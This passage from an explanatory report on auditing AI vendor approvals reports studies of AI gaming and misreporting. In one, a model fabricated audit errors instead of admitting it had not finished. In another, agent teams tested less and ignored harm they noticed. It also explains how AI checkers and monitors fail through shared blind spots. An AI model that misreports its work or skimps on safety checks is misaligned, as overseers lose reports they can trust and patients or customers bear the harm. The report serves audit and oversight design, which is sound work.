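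*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw it before or after forming their own opinion. Either order might therefore work if the company only wants good approvals. But an audit also has to measure how often the AI is wrong, which requires reviewers to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's.

Mixing some refused vendors into the reviewer's files probably also helps. Otherwise the reviewer knows that the AI approved every vendor in them, even without seeing its verdicts. The mix also makes vendors that deserve refusal less rare, and the company needs to sample refusals anyway.

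A longer explanation from the AI is a less promising remedy. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make the answer easy to check. A link to the page that shows the audit report's type should therefore be more useful than a paragraph about why the AI approved the vendor.

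### Adding a second reviewer

If each of two reviewers catches 60% of wrong approvals and they miss errors independently, at least one of them will catch 84%:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

The evidence from visual search is mixed on whether working in pairs helps. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs of people missed significantly fewer targets than people working alone. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group found no such benefit when it tried several remedies for the tendency to miss rare targets.

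*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also describes an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person searched for a different type. Similarly, one vendor reviewer could check what data the vendor can access while another confirms who runs the product and whether the audit report is genuine.

Double review also halves the number of files that can be checked in the same time. With time for 100 reviews and a 1% error rate, reviewing 100 files once would find 0.6 wrong approvals on average, while reviewing 50 files twice would find 0.42. If the aim is to find errors, reviewing more files once is better, with a second reviewer for disagreements and a small random subset.

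That subset can show whether reviewers apply the same standard, but it will rarely show how many errors they miss. At a 1% error rate, 20 files contain 0.2 wrong approvals on average. The capture-recapture method described earlier needs several errors that both reviewers had a chance to find, and a small company may not have that many such errors in a year.

### Planting wrong approvals

To measure directly how often reviewers catch defects, someone outside the checking team can add files with a known defect and an approval attached to the reviewers' queue. Only the reviewers receive these files, so the AI and the purchasing system never have to process them.

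Airports already test their screeners in a similar way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts an image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots the image learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

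Planted targets may also make people more alert. In one of Becker's experiments, students searched for a letter T or O that was rarely present. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback to 150 ordinary searches raised the share of real targets they found without increasing false alarms. But when every planted target was the same letter, the students became no better at finding the other one. A vendor team that plants only expired certificates might therefore train its reviewers to find only expired certificates.

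Not every study found a benefit. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's version, which used short bursts of frequent targets, improved detection but raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases to breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Measuring reviewers is therefore a stronger reason to plant wrong approvals than improving their performance.

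Planted files must look like ordinary ones and arrive throughout the year, because reviewers who receive 20 in one afternoon will probably guess that it is a test. If the company spreads 20 planted files among 100 real ones, about one file in six will be a wrong approval. That should make reviewers more alert than usual, so the measured sensitivity applies only while the planting continues.

### Correcting the measured error rate

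Suppose reviewers find that 2% of the approvals they check are wrong, and planted files show a sensitivity of 0.6. If the reviewers raise no false alarms, the 2% they found is 60% of the true rate:

true error rate = 2% ÷ 0.6 = 3.3%

For 2,000 approvals a year, this means about 67 wrong approvals instead of 40.

False alarms require a further correction. If f is the share of sound approvals that reviewers wrongly reject, then:

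true error rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

A false alarm rate (f) of 1% halves the estimate, to (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.6 − 0.01), or 1.7%. Confirming each reported error first, as recommended earlier, should bring f close to zero, so the simpler formula will do.

The reviewers' sensitivity is only an estimate. If they catch 12 of 20 planted files, the 95% interval for their sensitivity is 36% to 81%, so an observed error rate of 2% could mean a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 5.5%. That range leaves out the uncertainty from sampling the approvals. If the 2% came from 20 errors in 1,000 checks, its own 95% interval is 1.2% to 3.1%, or 2.0% to 5.1% after dividing by the estimated sensitivity of 0.6.

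A single sensitivity can also mislead if some errors are much harder to notice. Suppose that ten of those 20 errors were wrong digits and ten were broken rules, and that vendor reviewers catch them as often as Beck's online workers did:

10 ÷ 0.82 + 10 ÷ 0.31 = 12 + 32 = 44

The true rate would then be about 4.4%, and nearly three quarters of the wrong approvals would involve broken rules, although these made up only half of the errors found. Because the correction multiplies the errors found, it can't account for a type of error that reviewers never catch. If nobody ever calls an audit firm, for example, reviewers may miss every well-forged report.

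### Accountability and workload

Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues as evidence that people who feel accountable for their decisions check more and show less automation bias. Mosier's participants were students and commercial pilots doing simulated flight tasks. Those who felt accountable may have been more careful to begin with, so a company can't assume that putting a reviewer's name on a form will have the same effect.

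Asking reviewers to explain their decisions might help more. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which researchers must answer questions without help from AI. A vendor manager could pick a few completed spot checks each quarter and ask the reviewer to say who runs the product, what data it can reach, and which document proved it. Someone who had read only the summary would probably struggle to answer.

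Paying checkers for accuracy seems less promising. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a chance of a bonus, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%, so a larger one might work better.

Attitudes to AI mattered more in that experiment. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but also rejected more correct figures. A company could include at least one sceptic among its reviewers if someone else checks the errors the sceptic reports.

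Beck and colleagues also found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A vendor reviewer who rejects an approval may have to write a report and explain the decision to a disappointed design team, while agreeing with the AI takes one click. The company can reduce this difference in effort by requiring a short written reason for approvals and rejections alike and having someone else handle the follow-up.

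Limits on caseload are sensible, but nobody seems to know the right limit for vendor files. The fall in Anthropic's study came after about 50 quick requests, but a vendor reviewer might tire after far fewer long documents. Planted files could also help the company find the limit, if it compares how often reviewers catch them early and late in the day.

Giving people fewer decisions to review doesn't guarantee that they will review them better. Yan let some participants set rules in advance, which cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to about 11. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action individually. The two systems differed in other ways, so the drop in requests may not have caused the difference. But a company that cuts its reviewers' caseload should check that they spend the extra time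 on the source documents.

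## Can a second AI do the checking?

An AI checker is a second AI system that reviews the decisions of the first. It could read all 2,000 of a year's automatic approvals, including those of all 60 resellers in the earlier example. A team that checks a random sample of 100 would cover only 5% of the approvals and about three of the resellers. Having people check all 2,000 would cost $300,000, at $150 a check.

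But a checker that reads every file will still miss errors if it makes the same mistakes as the first AI. Suppose 20 approvals are wrong and 12 of them are for resellers. A checker that never looks for the company behind a reseller's product would miss those 12. If it caught 90% of the other eight, it would find only about seven of the 20.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

One precaution is to build the checker on another company's model. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested how much this is likely to help in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Using two large sets of multiple-choice answers, they looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

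| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even if different companies had made them. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it shared.

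In the same study, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, which is closer to vendor approval. A model's error was the gap between its rating and a person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Part of that correlation probably comes from the human ratings, since an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

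An approval has only two possible verdicts, so the checker's value depends on how often it is wrong when the first AI is wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides figures for a different task, judging how pairs of sentences are related. It tested nine models from seven families and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models were wrong 32% of the time on average, but their correlations imply that when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 59% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

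Kohli calculates that the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The models date from 2025 or earlier. A third of the items came from the ones that people disagreed about most, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion.

Newer models share errors too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, so a vote among them could not have got any of those right. Those 17 were 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

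People's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. A model from another company is still a better checker than a second copy of the model being checked, but a poor substitute for a person.

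### When both systems read the same false document

If a forged SOC 2 report looks exactly like a genuine one, no model, however capable, can tell them apart by reading them. The checker receives the same text in either case, so it has no basis for a different verdict.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much an AI judge's accuracy depends on the information it is given. Three judges, the most expensive costing 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, looked for statements that a source document didn't support. Their score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported statements flagged and the share of supported ones left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so even the worst judge with the source did much better than the best one without it.

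In one example, someone asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that its sources didn't say. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the sources, it flagged the answer because one of them gave a price per square foot.

A vendor checker that reads only the first AI's summary is in the same position as that judge. It needs the vendor's documents and, to catch a forgery, evidence from outside the file, such as a record of whether the audit firm holds a licence. But extra documents can do harm. Kumar and colleagues found that replacing the source with a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A certificate from a similarly named company might have the same effect.

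An AI checker does have one advantage over people because it can compare all the files with each other. In the earlier scenario, 30 vendors had used the same dishonest compliance provider. A random sample of 100 files would include one or two of that provider's reports, so a human reviewer might never notice the repetition. A program that compared all 2,000 files could find 30 nearly identical reports.

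### How many planted errors AI checkers catch

One of the worst results comes from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, asked it to check a table of facts that a person had extracted from 10 policy documents. They had put 39 deliberate errors in the table, and the model detected 2. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed every swap of two rows or two columns. It cited page numbers for many of the wrong entries it confirmed.

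That test used one model in late 2024, with deliberately simple instructions and five documents at a time. Models from 2026 do much better on some tasks, but their results vary widely.

*MedPhysBench* (2026) tested models on medical physics calculations, half of which contained a planted error. Five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, each detected at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. However, most of the planted errors were large, and a checker can redo a calculation from its inputs but can't do the same with a judgement about a vendor. Three weaker models caught significantly more errors when they saw only the result without the working, which is a reason to try hiding the first AI's explanation from the checker.

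Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. The reseller problem is also an omission, because the first AI's report leaves out the company that runs the product. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so some of the systems may have caught more errors just by reporting more problems overall.

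How many files the checker gets at once also matters. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on documents with planted errors. It found 50% of the errors when given one document at a time, but 2.8% in large batches, where it also invented errors instead of reporting that it hadn't finished. A vendor team should therefore submit each file separately and confirm that the checker's quotations appear in the file.

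Asking the second AI for an overall score is also risky. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes a test in which AI graders scored seven copies of a project, each with a different planted error. The error-free version scored 95% on average, and only fabricated data lowered the score substantially. A version that wrongly claimed to show cause and effect still scored 93%. Because a good overall score can hide a serious fault, a vendor checker should answer specific questions, such as which company stores the data.

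Teams often test a checker by reviewing the cases it flags, which reveals false alarms but not missed errors. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, used an automated system to compare claims in AI-written memos with company filings. Human reviewers agreed with the system on 188 (94%) of 200 claims it had marked as contradicted by the filings. They also reviewed 500 of the claims it had extracted from the memos and found that it had classified 91% correctly. Neither audit shows how many false claims the system accepted. The paper has no completed results for the claims marked as verified, which correspond to a vendor team's approvals.

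### What happens when AI agents work in teams

An AI checker often works in a chain with other agents that collect evidence and score the vendor. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents can check less when they share a job. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No solution could meet both the safety goal and the cost limit in the instructions.

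With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis patients than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. The teams tested the finished software less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. When the task was recommending news articles, the gaps were 3 to 17 points and the same behaviours explained them less well.

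Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for overall safety, let it change any part of the work, and give every agent a written safety specification. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and building software differs from checking vendors. But a company could reasonably make one agent responsible for the whole approval and give it a written definition of a wrong approval.

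The company also has to decide what happens when the checker fails. Vanguard-MAS keeps its original score if the evidence reviewer fails, which is risky when approval is automatic. United Nations University has the reviewer examine all the criteria in a single call, so one failure leaves the whole assessment unreviewed. The reviewer also looks only at criteria the system has already marked as met, so it can't detect that a question is missing.

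A checker that can reverse decisions by itself may also overturn correct ones. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), two small open models reviewed choices among policy options, and each replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. Ali then allowed a change only if a program could verify the reviewer's evidence that the original choice broke a rule and the new one didn't. This protected all the correct choices, and the reviewers still replaced just as many rule-breaking choices with the best option. But it also blocked some improvements to choices that broke no rule. A vendor checker could similarly be required to quote the page that contradicts an approval, and a person could then decide.

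### Combining the AI's verdicts with a human sample

The share of approvals that an AI checker flags isn't a reliable error rate, because the checker misses some wrong approvals and flags some sound ones. A random sample checked by people shows how far off it is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call the resulting method prediction-powered inference:

estimated error rate = AI's rate for all approvals + (people's rate in the sample − AI's rate in the sample)

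Suppose the AI checker flags 40 of 2,000 approvals, or 2%. People check a random 200 and find six wrong, or 3%. The AI flagged three of those 200, or 1.5%. The estimate is:

2% + (3% − 1.5%) = 3.5%

This comes to about 70 wrong approvals in the year, compared with 60 from the human sample alone. The estimate is higher because the AI flagged a smaller share of the files in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly fewer bad vendors than usual.

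The result is right on average even if the AI is badly biased, because the human sample measures the bias and the formula removes it. Survey statisticians used the same calculation, called the difference estimator, long before language models existed. In an independent test, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that the method's confidence intervals were valid, while those from an earlier way of correcting AI predictions generally weren't.

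For this method to work, the team must choose the 200 files at random and use the same model and instructions for all 2,000. It also can't use those 200 files to adjust the checker's instructions, or the checker will do better on them than on the rest. As in any audit of the AI, people also need to make their own decision on each file before they see the AI's verdict.

### When the AI narrows the uncertainty

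The 95% margin of error depends mainly on how often people and the AI disagree about individual files:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the AI's verdicts / 2,000)

In the example, people found six wrong approvals and the AI flagged three files, but these totals don't show how many files were on both lists. The margin would be plus or minus 2.4 percentage points without the AI, and the table shows the margin with it.

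| Files flagged by both | Disagreements | Margin, AI counted in full | Margin, AI weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 2 | 5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

As a rule of thumb, the second AI narrows the margin of error if it disagrees with human reviewers on fewer files than the number of wrong approvals the reviewers find. If it disagrees on more, the basic method gives a wider margin than ignoring the AI would.

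The last column uses a refinement from *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), which multiplies both of the AI's rates by a weight calculated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 uses only the human sample, so a useless checker does essentially no harm.

When all three flags are correct, 200 human checks give as precise an estimate as about 350 would without the AI. Much larger savings are unlikely. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can cut the number of human verdicts needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

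False alarms are the main difficulty when errors are rare. A checker might catch 96.7% of wrong approvals and flag 4% of sound ones, like the weakest results among the five leading models in *MedPhysBench*. At a 1% error rate, 200 files contain two wrong approvals on average, and the checker would raise about eight false alarms. Compared with using people alone, giving the checker's verdicts full weight would make the margin of error about twice as wide, by the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The best weight would make it about 9% narrower.

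As an alternative for teams with few human verdicts, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes setting limits on the AI checker's detection and false alarm rates, which reduces the uncertainty but adds a small bias. The limits need to come from similar files, because a checker that does well on calculations may do badly on resellers.

The margin formula is also unreliable when people and the AI never disagree. If they agreed on all 100 files in a smaller sample, the formula would give a margin of only 0.6 points around the AI's 2%, but by the rule of three, they could still disagree on up to 3% of all approvals.

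### Which checks people still have to make

An AI checker can take over much of the search for wrong approvals. At a 1% error rate, the checker in the *MedPhysBench* example would flag about 98 of the 2,000 files, including 19 of the 20 wrong approvals. A random sample of 98 files would contain about one. If people reviewed the flagged files, a team could do fewer of the human checks it now aims at edge cases.

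A second AI can't replace random human checks of the approvals it accepts. Suppose people also check 102 of the other 1,902 files and find no errors. Even if these reviewers never miss an error, up to about 55 wrong approvals could remain. Lowering that limit requires either more human checks or the assumption that the second AI performs as well on real vendors as it did in tests.

The company still needs a separate human sample for each group it worries about. Prediction-powered inference corrects the checker's errors on average across all vendors, so it can give the right overall rate even if the checker misses every wrongly approved reseller. The company should keep the 20 reseller checks in the earlier plan.

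Some of the human checks must also use evidence that neither AI has seen, such as a call to the audit firm. Prediction-powered inference corrects the AI's verdicts to match people's, so the estimate still leaves out errors that people miss. If reviewers recognise 60% of wrong approvals and raise no false alarms, the 3.5% in the example implies a true error rate of 3.5% ÷ 0.6, or about 5.8%.

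## When should the audit rate change, and what should follow a wrong approval?

A company that has just started using automatic approval knows little about how often its AI is wrong. After a year of checks that find no errors, it knows more and could reasonably check fewer approvals. It then needs a rule for when to increase the checks again, and a way to deal with the wrong approvals it finds.

### Dodge's rule for checking less

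Harold Dodge published a rule of this kind in 1943, for factories whose products came off the line one at a time. For vendor approvals, it would work like this:

1. Check every approval until i in a row are right.
2. Then check only a randomly chosen fraction f.
3. At the first wrong approval, go back to checking everything.

In the terms of *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), i is the "clearing number". Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the share of items that people check in the long run, where p is the error rate:

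share checked = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

Suppose a company sets i at 100 and f at 5%, and 1% of its approvals are wrong. The chance that 100 approvals in a row are right is 0.366, so the share checked is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.366), or 12.6%. That is about 250 of 2,000 approvals a year. Full checking lasts 173 approvals on average, because an error often restarts the count before it reaches 100. Sampling then lasts 2,000 approvals on average, of which people check 100.

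| AI's error rate | Share checked | Approvals still wrong after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.5% |

The last column peaks at about 1.5%. If the AI's error rate is higher than in the row with that peak, people spend so much time in full checking that they catch most of its errors. The main attraction of Dodge's plan is that the company gets this ceiling without knowing the error rate in advance. At an error rate of 1%, though, the plan catches only two or three of 20 wrong approvals a year. A company with 200 approvals a year would also need about ten months to finish the first stage.

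### What goes wrong when errors share a cause

Dodge assumed that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only 60%, runs of 100 apparently correct approvals become more common, so the share checked falls from 12.6% to 8.8%. Reviewers who miss more errors therefore check fewer approvals. At 60%, they would catch about one of the 20 wrong approvals each year.

He also assumed a process "in statistical control", which Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define as a constant chance of error and no connection between one item's error and another's. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that some limit holds even without this assumption. It is much weaker:

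highest share still wrong = (1 − f) / (1 + i × f)

For the same company, this is 15.8% instead of 1.5%. To reach 15.8%, the AI would have to be right on all 100 approvals during full checking and wrong on every one during sampling. People check one in 20 approvals during sampling, so on average 19 wrong approvals get through before they catch the twentieth, and 19 out of 120 is 15.8%. Hryniewicz reports the common criticism that only an "evil demon" would behave like this, but a company could cause a milder version by accident if it rewords its AI's instructions soon after moving to sampling.

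With a 5% audit rate, an average of 19 wrong approvals slip through before reviewers find the first one, whether the error rate is 1% or 50%. A higher error rate only means that reviewers find the first one sooner. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the errors in the decisions they audit, the average rises to about 32.

Going back to full checking affects only later approvals, so it does nothing about those 19. As a remedy, one version of a plan by Derman and colleagues has the inspector pick one item at random from each batch of, say, 20, and check the other 19 if that item is faulty. That suits a factory, where a worn tool tends to spoil neighbouring items. Wrongly approved vendors may have been approved months apart and have only a certificate in common, so the company has to look for vendors that share the cause of the error.

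When errors are concentrated in one group, it is also too easy to leave full checking. In the reseller example, the overall error rate is 0.6%, so a run of 100 approvals would contain no errors 55% of the time. The company could run Dodge's plan separately for resellers. With 60 resellers a year and i set to 100, it would check every reseller approval for at least 20 months, which seems right for a group where one approval in five is wrong.

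Hryniewicz considers the return to full checking after a single error the weakest point of the plan, since frequent switching is hard to organise. In 1951, Dodge and a colleague revised the plan so that inspectors keep sampling after an error and return to full checking only if they find another within the next k checks, where k usually equals i. In a second revision, inspectors also check the next four items after an error, to catch a sudden deterioration. Other statisticians added several levels of sampling, so that the rate falls in steps as the good record grows.

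For vendors, the four extra checks would be more useful on similar approvals than on the next ones in the queue. If the first wrong approval were for a reseller, checking four more resellers would have a 59% chance of finding another.

### Changes that should reset the rate

The company should return to full checking after some changes to the system, even if reviewers haven't found an error for years, because the clean record is evidence about the system as it was before the change.

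| Change | Approvals to check in full again |
|---|---|
| New model version, settings or instructions | All |
| New source of evidence, such as a different search provider | All that use it |
| Changed tier rule or form question | Those near the affected thresholds, and any that moved to a lower tier |
| New type of vendor | That type only |
| Serious doubts about an auditor or certificate provider | All that rely on it, including past ones |

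A model update that improves overall accuracy can still introduce errors on particular vendors. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied "negative flips", questions that an old model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. On one set of coding problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 each, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. The flips weren't limited to questions on which the old model had low confidence, and no single warning sign worked for every task and update, though the models tested were small. A vendor team therefore can't expect to find all such errors by rechecking only the approvals where the AI had low confidence.

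The team can compare the two versions by running a fixed set of requests through both and counting the share whose outcome changes, for example from "escalate" to "authorize", as *RADE* (2026) proposes. If 6 of 300 old vendor files get a different verdict, the drift is 2%, and someone can read all six. Some of the changes may be improvements. If no verdicts change and the 300 files were chosen at random, the upper limit under the rule of three is still changes in 1% of approvals, or 20 a year. The count also misses cases where the AI reaches the same verdict for a worse reason.

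The supplier may not announce a change. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) warn in *Recursive Governance* that a supplier can alter a model outside a bank's own change control. They suggest polling the supplier's systems for the current version and automatically changing the AI's approval status if that version differs from the one the bank tested.

That would not have caught a fault in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic. Two other bugs appeared that month, one of which could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Nobody had released a new model. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly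 because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and users' complaints looked like random variation.

A second case, from spring 2026, involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent and two related products to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
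- On 16 April, a new instruction limited the length of answers.

Several weeks of testing had found no problem with the new instruction, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface weren't affected, so whether a vendor team was affected would have depended on which product it had built on. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the agent's instructions, and plans trial periods and gradual rollouts for riskier changes. A vendor team could try a new instruction on a tenth of its requests first.

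*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of Claude models. When a prompt lacked some data, an older model filled in a structured form anyway, while three newer ones returned an empty form. The newer behaviour may be safer, but a vendor system that counts problems listed in the form could treat an empty one as a clean result. A piece of generated code also passed one day and failed the next with the same model. The researchers suspected a silent change by the provider, although a single failure could also be random.

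Version numbers don't reflect every change, so the fixed files are worth rerunning every week. One run of fifty files would almost certainly expose a fault that changed 16% of verdicts, but it would have only a 33% chance of exposing one that changed 0.8%, so the team would still need the ordinary sample.

### Following one wrong approval to 35 vendors

Suppose that in September a reviewer does a routine spot check on a survey company that stores customers' email addresses. The file contains a current security certificate, but it belongs to the company that hosts the vendor's servers. The AI mistook it for the vendor's own. A second reviewer confirms the error.

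The security team first limits the vendor's access by revoking its access tokens and telling the design team to stop collecting email addresses. Anonymous surveys can continue. These changes are easy to reverse if the vendor turns out to have good safeguards.

Next, someone looks for the cause by running the stored file ten more times with the same model and instructions. If the AI made the mistake only once, the error might be mostly random, but it makes the mistake all ten times. With the instructions the company used before March, it gets the file right every time. That month, an employee shortened the instructions and removed a sentence telling the AI to check whose name was on each certificate.

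The team then searches the files of every approval since March for the hosting company's certificate and finds it in 35 vendors' files, including the survey company's. It should also look for certificates that name any other outside company, and check a few files from before March in case the edit wasn't the only cause.

Rechecking the other 34 costs $5,100 at $150 each. The reviewers start with vendors that hold customer data. They know what to look for, so they should miss far fewer errors than in an ordinary spot check. Suppose 21 of the 35 vendors have adequate safeguards of their own, nine need restrictions, and five should have been refused. The team has then found 14 wrong approvals by following up on one spot check. Only the first belongs in the random sample's error count, because the team found the other 13 through a targeted search.

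Meanwhile, the company suspends automatic approval for any vendor whose certificate names another company. Other approvals can continue. Narayanan and Nagaraj would automate this step by keeping a map of which systems depend on which and blocking everything downstream of a failure. In their simulation of 17 AI agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. Their rule guarantees that result, so the simulation doesn't show how well the idea works in a real company, where the map may be incomplete.

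The team could restore the missing sentence, but a simple program that compares the name on the certificate with the vendor's name would be more dependable. The team then tests the new version on the 35 old files to see whether it fixes the known cases, on planted cases with other companies' certificates to see whether the fix works more generally, and on a few hundred files that the AI had judged correctly to see whether anything else has changed.

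Automatic approval can then resume for this group, with a person checking every decision until, say, 30 in a row are right. By the rule of three, the group's error rate could still be as high as 10%, so the team should keep sampling it separately.

### What each decision must leave behind

None of this tracing is possible unless the system saved the right information at the time of each approval.

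| Record | What it was needed for in the certificate case |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and full instructions | Rerunning the file and linking the error to the March edit |
| Dated copies of the documents and web pages the AI read | Finding the 35 vendors with the same certificate |
| Answers on the request form and the resulting tier | Rechecking vendors with customer data first |
| The AI's reason, with the page it relied on | Seeing that it treated the certificate as the vendor's own |
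| Each reviewer's first decision and any later change | Finding out whether someone had noticed the problem before |

Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend storing a hash of the instructions, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The company should keep the text too, because a hash can reveal an edit but not the original wording. It also needs copies of web pages instead of links, because the vendor may later rewrite its security page.

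The AI's stated reason is a useful lead, but it may not be what determined the verdict, so the team tested that reason by changing the instructions and rerunning the file.

Keeping all this evidence creates some risk, since audit reports are usually confidential. But Anthropic found in 2025 that its privacy controls kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations they needed to identify the bugs. A vendor team could restrict the archive to a few named people and record each time they use it.

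### Checking before or after approval takes effect

Dodge's inspectors removed or replaced faulty items before they left the factory. If a vendor team checks approvals only after they take effect, a wrong approval causes harm before the team reviews it.

If the average wrong approval costs the earlier figure of $20,000 and the loss builds up evenly over a year, a check 30 days after approval comes too late to prevent about $1,640 of it. If 1% of approvals are wrong and reviewers recognise 60% of those, checking before approval instead would save about $10 per vendor checked. Making a design team wait two days for a survey tool probably costs more than that.

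The loss often builds up unevenly. If the team uploads its whole customer list on the first day, nearly all the harm may be possible before anyone reviews the approval, so a check beforehand is worth up to the $120 calculated earlier. Checks before approval also make sense for vendors that can log in to company accounts and for payments the company couldn't recover. For other vendors, the company could grant limited access immediately and the rest after the check. For example, the design team could start with anonymous votes and add email addresses two days later.

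Whether reviewers check approvals before or after they take effect matters much less at a 5% audit rate than during full checking, because the other 95% take effect unchecked either way. With 2,000 approvals a year, full checking means about eight reviews each working day. If reviewers can handle only five a day, about 60 vendors will be waiting after a month.

### When strict rules discourage honest reporting

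A reviewer who knows that recording one error will create that queue has a reason to call the error minor. If reviewers recorded half of the wrong approvals as minor and didn't count them, the number of checks under Dodge's formula would fall from about 250 a year to 160, and the AI would appear to have improved.

The US food stamp program, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), provides unusually good evidence that people respond to such incentives. State employees check a random sample of their own state's cases, and federal staff recheck some of them. States could earn bonuses for low error rates and face penalties for high ones.

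The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general (USDA OIG) audited eight states and reported in 2015 that all eight had used methods to reduce errors instead of reporting them. Consultants had taught state reviewers to keep looking whenever they found an error, but not when a case seemed correct. In one case, a reviewer examined extra pay cheques to bring down a family's average income, which reduced the error from $91 to $74. In another, a state cut a $164 overpayment to $84 after a consultant suggested averaging child support over a longer period and asking about childcare costs that nobody had reported.

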